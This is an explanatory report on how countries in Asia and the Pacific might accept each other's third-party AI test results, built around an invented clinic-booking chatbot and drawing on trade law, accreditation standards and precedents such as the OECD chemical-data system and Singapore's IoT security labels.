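# Recognising third-party AI tests across borders in Asia and the Pacific

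## What is tested, who tests it and what a report says

In third-party testing of artificial intelligence (AI), a body independent of both the developer and the user tests an AI system using a set procedure and reports the results. The practice is new in Asia and the Pacific. Singapore began pairing companies that use generative AI with specialist testing firms in 2025, and by May 2026 its programme had covered 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026). When a tested product goes on sale in another country, a regulator or buyer there has to decide whether to accept the existing result or test again.

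Anyone who accepts a foreign test result assumes that the tester was competent and that another competent laboratory would have reached much the same result. They also assume that the test covered what their own rules require, that the product on sale is still the one the laboratory examined, and that the institutions behind the report are trustworthy. Any one of these assumptions can be wrong even if the others are right.

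### The clinic-booking assistant

The following example is invented. A company in Singapore sells a booking assistant to medical clinics. Patients write to it in ordinary language, and it finds a free slot, moves an appointment or tells them whether to fast beforehand. If a message sounds urgent, such as one mentioning chest pain, the assistant should pass it to staff at once.

The company rents access to a language model from an American developer and adds its own written instructions, a connection to each clinic's calendar, a list of services and a filter meant to block medical advice. The model is only the trained network, while the system also includes these instructions, tools, data and safeguards, as the clinics use them. The American developer may have tested the model at length and published good results, but none of that testing involved a clinic's calendar. A badly written calendar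 connection could show one patient's appointment to another however good the model is. The filter could also catch mistakes that the model would make on its own. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 post on the OECD's AI policy site, makes the same distinction between tests by model developers and tests by the companies that deploy their models.

The company hires an independent testing firm in Singapore. They agree on three risks to test, and the firm writes 200 test conversations for each, in English and Mandarin. Its report gives the assistant's version and settings, the test dates, the scoring method and the results. The assistant passed 194 of the 200 urgent messages to staff. It gave medical advice in 8 of the 200 conversations designed to prompt it, and disclosed another patient's booking in 1 of 200.

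Once it has that report, the company offers the assistant to a private hospital group in Seoul and a public hospital network in Australia.

### First, second and third parties

The standard vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publish many standards jointly. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines conformity assessment as any demonstration that a product, process, organisation or other object meets stated requirements, and classifies it by who carries it out. The classification applies to the booking assistant as follows.

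| Who runs the test | Party | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own engineers | First | They work for the provider |
| An outside consultant under the company's direction | First | The provider controls the work |
| The Seoul hospital group's IT department | Second | The hospital would use the assistant |
| A regulator that protects patients as consumers | Second | It represents the users' interest |
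| The independent testing firm in Singapore | Third | The provider does not control it, and it has no user interest |

The consultant is the easiest to misclassify. An outside firm that spends a month attacking the assistant still counts as a first party if it acts for the company and under the company's control. Payment alone does not establish control, since the company also pays the Singapore testing firm. Whether that payment affects the testing firm's judgement is a question of impartiality, which ISO/IEC define separately as objectivity about the outcome.

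The table also classes a regulator's own tests as second-party. If a Korean regulator reran all 600 conversations itself, that would be a second-party test, and so would a rerun by a government institute under the regulator's control. Official status can give a test legal force, but it does not make it a third-party test.

### From a test to a certificate

ISO/IEC defines testing as determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure. The figure of 194 out of 200 is the result of such a test, but on its own it is neither a pass nor a fail.

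A certifier needs a stated requirement to compare the test result with. Suppose a certification scheme required booking assistants to pass on at least 95% of urgent messages. A certifier would review the evidence, decide that the assistant's 97% meets the requirement and issue a statement saying so. ISO and IEC call this certification if an independent third party issues the statement, and a declaration if the company issues it for its own product. If the scheme required 99%, the same assistant with the same test report would not get a certificate.

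A foreign reader who can interpret a test report can do more with it than with a certificate. The Australian hospital network could apply its own threshold to the figure of 194, but it would learn from a bare certificate only that the assistant had met someone else's threshold. However, the body that issued a certificate can suspend or withdraw it when the product stops meeting the requirement, while a test report describes the assistant only in the weeks when the firm tested it. Neither document is a warranty, and ISO/IEC note that a statement of conformity does not by itself provide contractual or other legal guarantees.

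The procedure for testing generative AI is still unsettled. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* describes a proposed standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarking (scoring systems on a fixed set of tasks) and red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave). Singapore proposed it to make test results easier to reproduce and compare.

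### A certificate for the company is not a test of the chatbot

Many AI companies can already show a different kind of certificate, for ISO/IEC 42001. This standard, published in 2023, covers AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to manage its AI. The Singapore Accreditation Council's *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* lists governance, risk management and ethical considerations among its subjects.

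Suppose the booking company holds this certificate. An auditor has checked whether the company assigns responsibility for AI risks, assesses those risks and works to improve how it manages them. The auditor does not need to send the assistant 200 messages about chest pain, so the company could earn its certificate honestly whether the assistant missed 6 urgent messages in 200 or 60. The certificate is some evidence that the company would notice 60 missed messages and act on them, but it is not evidence of how many the assistant misses.

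The test report, by contrast, doesn't cover how the system is managed, including who approves updates, who reads complaints or what happens when the American developer replaces the model. The testing firm would have recorded the same 194 even if the only record of the filter settings was one engineer's memory and she planned to resign the next month. A hospital signing a three-year contract has good reason to care about these things, and the management certificate is more useful for assessing them.

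Ko (2026), in *APR secures dual AI certifications for beauty devices*, reports that the Korean cosmetics company APR obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification for its management system and, separately, an AI Trust Mark from the Norwegian certification organisation Nemko. For the management system, APR set up 46 types of document covering its AI services from planning to disposal. The Nemko mark applies to one feature of one device, a mode that recommends skincare routines and treatment intensity. APR announced the two together as a pair of international AI certifications, and a foreign buyer could easily confuse them. According to APR, the Nemko mark shares frameworks with the European Union's AI Act and with American risk-management guidance. That describes where the criteria came from, and a buyer would still want to see what Nemko measured and what it found.

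### The chain behind the report

Nobody at the hospital group in Seoul watched the test, and its staff may never have heard of the firm that ran the conversations and wrote the report. Their reason for believing the report is that an accreditation body examined the firm and found it competent, and that the hospital group, or a Korean authority on its behalf, has some reason to rely on that body.

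Accreditation is thus a finding about the tester. ISO/IEC define it as a third party's formal demonstration that an assessment body is competent, impartial and consistent in specific activities. Everyday usage is looser. GovInsider's headline describes Singapore as "certifying" testing firms, which ISO/IEC would call accrediting them. The headline refers to the AI Tester Accreditation Programme (AI TAP) of the AI Verify Foundation, a not-for-profit subsidiary of Singapore's media and technology regulator. The Foundation has since launched the programme and named a first batch of testers. The Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* warns buyers that accreditation does not guarantee the safety of the systems a firm tests, and that buyers bear the remaining risk.

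The word "specific" in the ISO/IEC definition means that accreditation covers only the activities it names. If the Singapore firm were accredited only for testing data leaks, its accreditation would support its finding about leaked bookings but not its finding about urgent messages, even though both are in the same report. A careful reader in Seoul would check each finding against the accredited scope.

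The management certificate depends on a separate chain of accreditation. The Singapore Accreditation Council accredits certification bodies, which audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001. When it opened the programme in February 2025, the council assessed certifiers partly against a final draft of ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for bodies that audit AI management systems. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems*, a page from an American accreditation body, now lists the published 2025 edition of ISO/IEC 42006. If a company holds both documents, its foreign customer therefore has to check each chain separately.

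### Who would rely on the result, and what a repeat costs

Different readers might want the Singapore report for different reasons. A regulator needs to know whether the assistant meets a legal requirement, and whether the law allows it to accept a foreign tester's finding on that point. The Australian hospital network, as a public purchaser, must be able to defend its choice afterwards, so it would probably look for a recognised accreditation to cite in the tender file. The private group in Seoul can in principle rely on any evidence that persuades it, and can ask the company to back the report with a promise in the contract.

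An insurer covering the clinics against negligence claims would want to know the assistant's failure rate and would have little use for a pass mark. If a clinic received 500 urgent messages a year and the assistant missed 3% of them, as in the test, it would miss 15. The less the test conversations resemble what patients write, the less reliable this estimate is.

If none of these readers can use the report, somebody pays for another test. *A five-step roadmap* argues that evaluations which vary little between regions could lower companies' costs and make it easier for new firms to enter the market. The argument is reasonable, but the post doesn't estimate the saving, so the arithmetic here is illustrative.

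Say a full test costs S$60,000. Three countries that each insist on their own will cost the company S$180,000. Now suppose Korea and Australia accept the Singapore result, each adding a local supplement for S$15,000 (Korean-language conversations, for example) and spending S$5,000 on checking the foreign report. The total falls to S$100,000. In general, with *n* countries, a full test at *T*, a supplement at *L* and a check at *C*, recognition saves

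(*n* − 1) × (*T* − *L* − *C*).

The saving depends heavily on *L*. If the local supplement cost S$50,000, because nearly everything about the assistant had to change for Korean patients, recognition would save S$5,000 per country, which would hardly justify the diplomatic effort. Frequent updates increase the saving. If the company put four new versions a year through the whole round, it would save four times as much.

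Repeat tests take time as well as money. Three six-week tests, one after another, take more than four months, and the company may well have changed the assistant before the last one ends. The AI Verify Foundation describes technical testing services as still in "nascent supply", so a repeat test occupies specialists who could be examining a product that nobody has tested. Meanwhile, buyers wait or buy without evidence. A second test can still be useful, since it may catch something the first one missed.

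### No general duty to accept

As of early December 2026, no general treaty in the region is known to require a country to accept another's AI test. The closest is the Framework Agreement on Mutual Recognition Arrangements (ASEAN, 2025), which provides for members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations to accept each other's test results, but only under separate arrangements for particular product sectors. The text names no such arrangement for AI, but members could write one because its definition of a product includes services. Korea and Australia are not parties to the agreement.

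ASEAN governments signed a second, broader pact, the Digital Economy Framework Agreement, on 14 November 2026. Cepeda (2026), in *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*, reports that it is legally binding, has common rules on AI and takes effect 180 days after signing. Singapore's deputy prime minister named digital payments, business identities and electronic trade documents as possible first projects. The text was still unpublished on 15 November, according to *東協11國簽署數位經濟框架協定DEFA，條文尚未公布* (2026) on the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞, so it may include a clause on AI tests. Before the signing, techUK's *ASEAN concludes the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA)* expected the pact to include mutual recognition, but of national data protection rules. Pitlo (2026), in *ASEAN digital pact opens new space for China-ASEAN cooperation*, notes that an upgraded trade agreement between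 China and ASEAN, due in force on 1 December, also covers the digital economy. Pitlo mentions no provision on AI testing.

The three countries in the example do cooperate. In June 2026 Korea signed a memorandum on AI standards with Singapore, Australia, Britain and Canada, which provides for joint workshops and guidance, according to Haberler's *Güney Kore, yapay zeka standardizasyonunda işbirliği için 4 ülkeyle mutabakat zaptı imzaladı* (2026). Korea and Singapore have also jointly tested AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) for data leaks. In July the 21 economies of the Asia-Pacific forum APEC backed open-source AI with "strong security assurance" in a joint statement, according to The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026), but the statement is not a treaty. None of this is known to require anyone in Seoul or Australia to accept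 the booking company's report.

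## What it means to accept another country's test

A country can accept a foreign test in four ways, which differ in how much authority it hands over. Its regulator can take the foreign laboratory's report as evidence and then make its own judgment of the product. It can accept a foreign body's certificate that the product meets the importing country's rules. It can treat the other country's rules as equivalent, so a product that meets those rules doesn't also have to meet the importing country's. Or the government can leave buyers to decide whether the report is good enough.

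The choice matters a great deal for the booking assistant from Singapore. Suppose Singapore required such assistants to forward at least 95% of urgent messages to staff, and Korea required 98%. The assistant forwarded 97% in its Singapore test.

| What Korea accepts | What Korea still decides | What happens to the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The Singapore firm's test report | Whether 97% is enough | Korea believes the figure and turns the assistant down |
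| A Singapore body's certificate that a product meets the Korean rule | What the rule requires, and which foreign bodies may certify | The Singapore body refuses the certificate, because 97% falls short of 98% |
| Singapore's rule as equivalent | Whether a 95% rule protects Korean patients well enough | The assistant goes on sale |
| Nothing, because Korea has no rule and leaves the matter to buyers | Nothing | Each hospital makes up its own mind |

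Korea gives up the least control if it takes the report only as evidence. It would trust a measurement made in Singapore, but it would apply its own threshold and could ask for extra test conversations in Korean. Accepting certificates goes further, because a Singapore body would make the final decision on each product. That body would have to know the Korean rule as well as a Korean certifier does, including any official guidance that exists only in Korean. If Korea treated the Singapore rule as equivalent, it would be relying on Singapore's lawmakers as well as its testers. If Singapore later lowered its threshold to 90%, Korean hospitals could end up with worse assistants without any change in Korean law, so Korea would need a way to reopen the equivalence decision.

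A buyer who voluntarily accepts a report commits nobody else. The private hospital group in Seoul could sign a contract based on the Singapore report while another hospital asked for a new test. The Australian hospital network could state in its tender that it accepts reports from accredited foreign testers. Neither could waive a legal requirement. If Korea did have a 98% rule, the assistant would still have to meet it, even if the Seoul group trusted the report.

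Recognition agreements also differ in who signs them. Mainwaring, in *Mutual Recognition Agreements*, distinguishes agreements between testing and certification bodies, between accreditation bodies, and between governments. Agreements between governments may be binding, like those the European Union has with Canada and the United States, or non-binding, like those of APEC.

### The duty in trade law

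Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have a general but weak duty to accept each other's test results. Under Article 6.1 of the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, they must accept the results of other members' conformity assessment "whenever possible", even if the procedures differ from their own. The importing member must first be satisfied that the foreign procedure gives assurance equivalent to its own. That judgement is largely the importing member's to make, so Korea would have to take the Singapore report seriously but could still turn it down.

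Under Article 6.1, governments may also need to settle two matters first. One is whether the foreign body has "adequate and enduring" technical competence, and members must count accreditation to international standards as an indication of it. The other is whether to accept results only from bodies that the exporting government has designated.

The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade uses weaker wording where members would give up more authority. Members "shall ensure" that they accept foreign test results where they can. Articles 6.3 and 6.4 only encourage them to negotiate mutual recognition agreements and to let foreign bodies take part in their assessment procedures. Article 2.7 only requires them to give "positive consideration" to treating foreign rules as equivalent.

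Article 5 limits a country that insists on its own assessment. Under Article 5.1.2, the procedure may not be stricter than necessary to give adequate confidence that the product conforms, taking account of the risks if it does not. If Korea ordered a full repeat of the 600 English and Mandarin conversations, Singapore could fairly ask what the repeat added. Korea would have a much better case for requiring 200 new conversations in Korean. If a product changes after assessment, Article 5.2.7 limits the new assessment to what is necessary to check that it still complies, which would help a company that releases four versions a year. Article 5.3 allows countries to carry out reasonable spot checks.

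These rules may not apply to the booking assistant. The agreement covers products, and a government could argue that an assistant supplied over the internet is a service. Article 1.4 also excludes the specifications that government bodies write for their own purchases. The Australian public hospital network could therefore demand a local test in its tender without breaching these articles, though the WTO's separate agreement on government procurement might apply.

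### Accreditation binds nobody by itself

Accreditation can help satisfy a regulator, but it does not oblige the regulator to accept anything. Accreditation bodies inspect one another and recognise one another's findings through worldwide arrangements. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), launched on 1 January 2026, now brings these arrangements together. The German accreditation body DAkkS (2026) points out that such an arrangement can lead to mutual recognition only if a WTO member's law or a contract in a voluntary scheme refers to it.

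The Department of Standards Malaysia, which accredits laboratories, joined the worldwide recognition arrangement for testing in January 2003. The department's list of specific government acceptances has only two American entries. The US telecoms regulator has recognised accredited Malaysian laboratories' reports on electromagnetic interference since 2017, and the US environmental regulator has recognised their reports on formaldehyde since 2019. The earlier acceptance came 14 years after the department joined the arrangement, and each covers one kind of test.

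A Korean regulator could likewise ignore the Singapore testing firm's report until a Korean law or regulation referred to the arrangement, even if Korea's accreditation body regarded the firm's accreditation as equal to its own. The Seoul hospital group could make the accreditation a binding requirement much sooner by writing it into a purchase contract.

### Telecoms equipment

The region's oldest precedent that bears directly on test reports is APEC's *Mutual Recognition Arrangement for Conformity Assessment of Telecommunications Equipment* (1998), which covers telephones, radio equipment and other devices that telecoms regulators control. It took effect on 1 July 1999. Participants can join its two phases separately. In Phase I they accept test reports from each other's laboratories, and in Phase II they accept certifications of equipment.

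Under Phase I, the importing economy (APEC calls its members "economies") publishes a list of the technical rules it wants covered. An authority in the exporting economy then designates laboratories competent to test against those rules, often with the help of an accreditation body. Once the importing economy has recognised a laboratory, it accepts that laboratory's reports. APEC's *A Guide for Conformity Assessment Bodies* contrasts this with the traditional pattern, in which testing took place in the importing economy.

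The laboratory always tests against the importing economy's rules. The arrangement expressly excludes any finding that two economies' rules are equivalent, and APEC ministers endorsed a separate arrangement for recognising equivalence only in October 2010, according to APEC. If the booking assistant were tested under the telecoms model, the Singapore firm would run the test Korea had specified, in Korean if Korea required it, and send the report to Seoul.

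Regulators keep most of their powers under the arrangement. A government that doubts a foreign laboratory's competence can challenge it in writing, and the laboratory has at least 60 days to respond or fix the problem. If the government then withdraws recognition, it continues to accept the laboratory's earlier results unless it has good cause not to. Governments can still order a recall or ban imports when equipment breaks their rules, but they must notify the affected parties within 15 days. The arrangement requires laboratories to be competent but not to be third parties, so a supplier's own laboratory can qualify.

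Regulators still use the arrangement. In February 2026 Chen, a director general at Taiwan's telecoms regulator, recognised an American laboratory under Phase I (Chen 2026). It is less clear how much money the arrangement has saved. In APEC's *Fostering International Trade*, an industry representative from Singapore says that it gives companies a first-mover advantage, but this is a beneficiary's opinion rather than a measurement of savings.

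The main limit of the APEC Tel MRA is that it creates no legal duty by itself. Participation is voluntary, as NIST's *APEC Tel MRA* notes, and governments that want a binding commitment have to make one separately, for example by exchanging letters. According to *In Compliance Magazine*, the agreement is multilateral in form, but pairs of governments put it into practice voluntarily. Hong Kong, for instance, began Phase I with Australia, Singapore and Taiwan in 1999.

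A related arrangement for electrical equipment suggests that governments readily join the easy part of such a scheme and then stop. It has three parts: the first covers exchanging information, the second test reports and the third certificates. According to a table kept by APEC, Australia and Brunei joined all three, while Chile, China, Hong Kong, Indonesia and Japan joined only the first.

### Chemical safety data

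Governments went much further for chemicals. The *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981) legally requires members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) to accept safety data from one another if the laboratory followed agreed test methods and principles of good laboratory practice. The duty covers only the data. Each country still decides what data to ask for and how to interpret them, so two regulators can accept the same rat study and reach opposite decisions about the pesticide.

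The present system has three conditions, which the OECD sets out:

1. The study followed the OECD's test guidelines and its principles of good laboratory practice.
2. A national monitoring programme has inspected the laboratory.
3. The OECD has evaluated that national programme and found it satisfactory.

If a study meets all three, every participating country has to accept the data. The original 1981 decision required only the agreed methods and principles. Governments then found that they needed inspections to support the duty to accept data. According to Canadian government guidance, a 1989 decision limited the duty to countries that set up authorities to inspect laboratories and audit studies.

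Countries outside the OECD can join, but the terms are demanding. A newcomer must accept other countries' data while it is still setting up its own inspections, and the OECD procedure requires a visit by a team of three experts before the newcomer can become a full participant. Seven non-members have joined, including India, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Korea and Australia take part as OECD members, so all three countries in the booking example must already accept each other's chemical data.

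The OECD puts the saving at about €309 million a year. OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* explains the figure, which is an estimate for the organisation's whole chemicals programme after costs. Pesticides account for most of it. Companies launch about 11 new pesticides a year, each needs around €21.5 million of testing, and each goes on sale in 3.5 world regions on average. From a survey of industry, the OECD assumed that without the system each further region would refuse 35% of foreign pesticide data. The saving on pesticides is then

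11 × €21.5 million × 2.5 × 0.35 ≈ €207 million.

That is about two thirds of the gross saving, from 11 products. The refusal rate is an estimate of what would happen in a situation nobody has observed, and the result is proportional to it. At a refusal rate of 10%, the saving on pesticides would be €59 million. The OECD considers its rate conservative because it doubts that countries would accept so much data produced by unfamiliar methods.

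The OECD assumes that regulators would accept 65–70% of foreign data even with no system in place. A similar assumption would reduce the booking company's illustrative saving, which was S$80,000 if Korea and Australia would both otherwise have required a full test. If each had only a 35% chance of requiring one, the expected saving would be S$28,000. An AI test at S$60,000 also costs far less than a pesticide dossier, so recognition of AI tests would have to cover a great many products to save comparable sums.

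### Security labels for smart devices

The closest precedent for AI is already in place between Singapore and Korea. Singapore labels internet-connected consumer devices, such as cameras and smart speakers, with one to four stars for cybersecurity. One star requires basics such as unique default passwords and software updates. Three stars require an approved laboratory to examine the device's software, and four stars also require the laboratory to try to break into the device.

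Singapore and Korea signed their agreement on 16 October 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2025. According to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Singapore Signs Mutual Recognition Arrangements with Republic of Korea and Germany* (2024), Korea's scheme has three levels (Lite, Basic and Standard) and requires a third-party laboratory test at each. Singapore treats a Korean certificate at Basic or above as meeting its three-star requirements, and Korea treats a Singaporean rating of three or four stars as meeting Basic.

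This arrangement is an example of equivalence, because the two agencies kept their own requirements and matched their levels. The matching loses some detail. Korea treats a device that earned four stars in Singapore by withstanding attempted break-ins the same as a three-star device. Singapore does not recognise Korea's lowest level, even though a laboratory tested the device.

Singapore has made similar agreements with four other countries, Finland, Germany, Britain and, most recently, Japan. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *About Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT* gives the levels for Finland and Germany, and its *Singapore Signs MOU with the United Kingdom on Cooperation on Mutual Recognition* (2025) gives the terms for Britain. The agency's *Singapore Signs Memorandum of Cooperation with Japan on Mutual Recognition* (2026) reports the agreement with Japan.

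| Partner | Date | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | Signed 2021 | Finnish label counts as three stars, and three stars or more meet the Finnish requirements |
| Germany | Signed 2022, widened 2024 | German label counts as two stars, and two stars or more meet the German requirements |
| Korea | In force January 2025 | Korean Basic or above counts as three stars, and three stars or more count as Basic |
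| Britain | In force January 2026 | Any Singapore label meets British law; compliant British products get a simpler application for one star |
| Japan | In force June 2026 | A streamlined application in each direction |

The British terms are justifiably unequal because British law sets three minimum requirements, which the Singapore agency regards as equivalent to one star. Such agreements also depend on the schemes behind them. Finland ended its labelling scheme on 31 July 2025, so there is no longer a Finnish label to recognise.

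By March 2026, manufacturers had applied for Singapore labels for more than 1,000 products. That figure measures interest in the label, not how many products used it to enter another market. The labels also rate only security, so a smart speaker could earn four stars and still give terrible advice to a caller with chest pain.

### Common Criteria, where recognition shrank

Governments have also cut back recognition. The Common Criteria are an international method for evaluating the security of information technology products. They have seven levels of assurance, and evaluators examine products more deeply at higher levels. Under an arrangement from May 2000, participating governments recognised one another's certificates up to level 4, according to the testing laboratory atsec (2012).

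In September 2012 the governments' joint committee agreed to change this. It wanted evaluations to rest on shared "protection profiles", written jointly by governments, vendors and laboratories, that would each set out the security requirements for one type of product. According to the CCRA Management Committee's *CCRA Vision Statement* (2012), all the nations agreed that such profiles would help make results repeatable and comparable, but two objected to limiting recognition to level 2 where no shared profile applied.

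Governments adopted the limit anyway in the new arrangement, which dates from 8 September 2014. *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from Germany's cybersecurity office (BSI), describes its scope. Governments recognise a certificate if the evaluators strictly followed a shared profile. Otherwise they recognise it only up to level 2, plus an added component on fixing flaws. They still recognise certificates issued under the old terms.

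atsec (2013), an evaluation laboratory, saw a more basic problem. It argued that the arrangement had never specified what technical competence laboratories and national schemes needed, and had no detailed procedures for overseeing them. Without these, atsec saw no way to ensure comparable results. It also counted 119 published profiles nearly a year after the committee's announcement, none of them yet of the new shared kind. atsec sells evaluations, so it had a commercial interest in the outcome, but the oversight it wanted would have applied to its own work too.

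The history suggests that trust breaks down first where results depend most on the evaluator's skill and judgement. Red teaming an AI system depends heavily on both. If a firm gets a system to give medical advice in only 8 of 200 attempts, the system's filter may be well built, or the firm may not be very good at getting around it.

### What the lasting arrangements share

The arrangements that have lasted share three features. Laboratories follow a written method that all sides know, somebody inspects the laboratories or checks their competence, and the scope is narrow, such as electromagnetic interference, chemical toxicity or the security of a home router. These are only a few cases, and governments may have chosen easy subjects, so the pattern doesn't prove that the three features cause success. The retreat on the Common Criteria fits the pattern, though, since governments kept recognition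 where a shared profile set the requirements or the evaluation was shallow.

AI testing does not yet have a stable method. The standard that Singapore proposed for benchmarking and red teaming is meant to provide one, but for now two competent firms could write quite different sets of 200 urgent messages. A stable method can still be revised. The OECD has more than 160 test guidelines for chemicals and amends them almost every year. Participants can see which version a laboratory used and what changed, and AI testers could number and publish their test sets in the same way.

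Laboratory inspections have begun with the first batch of testers in Singapore's accreditation programme. The chemicals system also requires outside experts to evaluate the national inspectors.

A narrow scope is the easiest of the three to arrange because governments can simply choose one. Of the three findings in the booking assistant's report, other countries would probably accept the one about leaked bookings most readily. Showing one patient another patient's appointment is a failure in Seoul, Sydney and Singapore, whereas what counts as medical advice may depend on local law. An agreement limited to data leaks would leave out the finding about chest pain, which matters most to patients, but governments could reach such an agreement sooner and learn from it.

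The precedents are less useful for a product that keeps changing. A pesticide's active ingredient stays the same from year to year, but the booking assistant may change within a month if the American developer replaces the model it runs on.

### The argument for recognition

The case for accepting a foreign AI test can be set out as an argument with five premises:

1. The tester is competent and impartial.
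2. Another competent tester would get an agreeing result.
3. The test answers the question the importing country asks.
4. The result holds for the version and conditions of local use.
5. If the tester or the product fails, somebody will find out and act on it.

Therefore the importing country can rely on the result without repeating the test.

The premises state what a government would need to believe to be "satisfied" under Article 6.1. They also help identify which premise is in dispute. For example, one Australian official might refuse the report because she thinks the Singapore firm is careless, and another because he thinks conversations in English and Mandarin are irrelevant to Greek-speaking patients. Better accreditation would persuade only the first official.

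How much a country needs from each premise depends on what it is accepting. A regulator that takes the test report as evidence can tolerate a partial answer to its question and fill the gap itself. If it accepts a foreign certificate, the foreign body must have answered the whole question. A private buyer can make up for doubts about later failures with a contract that lets it cancel and claim damages.

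One objection is that five conditions are a lot to ask. If each were 90% likely to hold, independently of the others, all five would hold only 59% of the time. The true figure would be higher because the conditions tend to go together. A careful tester, for example, is also more likely to record the right version and get a repeatable result. Still, a reader who is fairly confident about each condition can be much less confident about the conclusion that depends on all five.

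The objection leaves out the alternative, which is a new test in Korea. That test would address Korea's question and local conditions, but the tester could still be careless, another laboratory might disagree, and failures could go unnoticed afterwards. On the same invented odds, but with the premises about Korea's question and local conditions treated as certain, the new test would be sound 73% of the time. A supplement of Korean conversations, run on the version that Korean clinics will use, would address the same two premises for S$15,000 instead of S$60,000. Whether it would do as well depends on how much of the rest of the Singapore result applies in Korea.

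## How a foreign tester's competence is established

The hospital group in Seoul has no direct way of knowing whether the Singapore firm that tested the booking assistant is competent. Teo (2026), Singapore's minister for digital development, gave this difficulty as the reason for accrediting AI testers in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*. She said that companies that deploy AI naturally ask "who can I trust as a tester?"

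Older industries rely on accreditation bodies, which examine laboratories and one another. A hospital in Seoul that trusts Korea's accreditation body can therefore come to trust a foreign laboratory that no Korean has visited.

### What a laboratory has to show

The standard for testing laboratories is ISO/IEC 17025. Qualified assessors examine a laboratory's management system and technical competence, according to *Testing Laboratories*, a page from the Korea Laboratory Accreditation Scheme (KOLAS).

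The laboratory has to show that its method is fit for purpose. For a published standard method, it only needs to verify that it can carry the method out properly, but it has to validate a method it wrote itself. The Singapore firm wrote its own 600 conversations, so it would need evidence that they measure what it claims in its report. It could ask nurses whether the 200 urgent messages really are urgent, and compare some of its automatic scores with a doctor's. It could also switch off the assistant's rule for urgent messages and run the test again. If the score barely changed, the method would not be fit for purpose, because it would have failed to detect that the rule was off.

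The standard also requires the laboratory to evaluate the uncertainty of its results, or at least to estimate it where a strict calculation isn't possible. The firm wrote the 200 urgent messages itself, so they are not a random sample of what patients send. If they were, a score of 194 would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 94% to 99%, which includes both the invented Singaporean threshold of 95% and the invented Korean one of 98%. Even then, the interval would account only for chance in the choice of messages, and not for the possibility that the assistant will answer the same message differently on another day or that two scorers will disagree about whether it alerted the staff.

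Records must be detailed enough for the laboratory to repeat the work under conditions as close as possible to the original ones. For a chatbot, that means recording the exact messages, the full replies, the scores, the model version and the settings of every filter.

ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to keep looking for risks to its impartiality and to resist commercial pressure. A fee from the booking company is normal. The risk would be more serious if that company supplied half the testing firm's income, or if the testing firm had helped write the filter it later tested.

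### Which standard applies to whom

A laboratory is only one of the bodies that might assess the assistant, and each has its own standard.

| Standard | Who has to meet it | In the booking example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | The firm that ran the 600 conversations |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Experts who visit a clinic and judge whether it has installed the assistant safely |
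| ISO/IEC 17065 | Product certifiers | A body that certifies the assistant against a 95% rule |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Management system certifiers | The auditor of the booking company's management |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Certifiers of AI management systems, on top of 17021-1 | The same auditor, who must also understand AI |
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies | The body that accredits any of the above |

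Under ISO/IEC 17011, an accreditation body may not sell testing, certification or consultancy, since it would be judging its competitors or its customers. The people who decide on an accreditation must be different from those who carried out the assessment. The accreditation body must reassess each laboratory at least every five years, and normally visit it at least every two.

Testing and inspection are hard to separate for AI. A laboratory follows a set procedure, while inspectors may use professional judgement to decide whether something meets a general requirement. Red teaming has elements of both, because a good red teamer also improvises. In the United States, ANAB (2026) used the inspection standard to accredit NVIDIA's Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab, which evaluates the safety of robots and other physical AI. The companies it serves build their systems with NVIDIA's Halos products,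 so NVIDIA has a commercial interest in their success. A foreign authority would reasonably ask how the lab prevents that interest from influencing its inspectors.

Committee members are still drafting a further standard, ISO/IEC 42007, which will set out a general framework for assessing AI systems rather than the organisations behind them. In its *適合性評価サブワーキンググループ（適合性評価 SWG） 2025 年度活動報告書* (2026), a working group at Japan's AI Safety Institute doubts that assessors will use the framework directly and expects them to combine other standards on AI systems instead.

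### How accreditation bodies examine one another

The Asia Pacific Accreditation Cooperation (APAC), which is separate from the trade forum APEC, examines accreditation bodies in this region. According to APAC, 63 of its 70 members have signed its mutual recognition arrangement. The other seven are associate members whose accreditations the arrangement doesn't cover.

APAC's *Strengthening Global Trust through Accreditation* reports 90,690 accredited scopes in September 2025. It gives 89,946 for the year before, but the two components of that figure add up to only 84,946, so the number probably grew by about 7% rather than less than 1%. It also reports 222 evaluators, including trainees, nominees and technical experts. The 63 signatories are on a four-year evaluation cycle, so the evaluators have about 16 evaluations a year to staff. Employers donate the evaluators' time.

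A manual that APAC (2026) revised in February sets out the procedure for joining. An applicant must have operated under ISO/IEC 17011 for at least three years. In that time it must have taken accreditations through the whole cycle, from application to renewal, without relying on other bodies' assessments. It needs at least two accredited laboratories or certifiers in each scope it applies for. It must apply at least six months before the date it wants, and the signatories vote on whether to go ahead.

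A management committee then appoints a team leader, who proposes the other members. Several rules are meant to stop evaluators from becoming too friendly with the bodies they evaluate. The committee avoids using the same leader twice in a row for the same body, and it should avoid a leader whose own employer was recently evaluated by someone from the applicant. On a repeat evaluation, most of the team should be new. The applicant may object to any team member and pays the team's travel costs.

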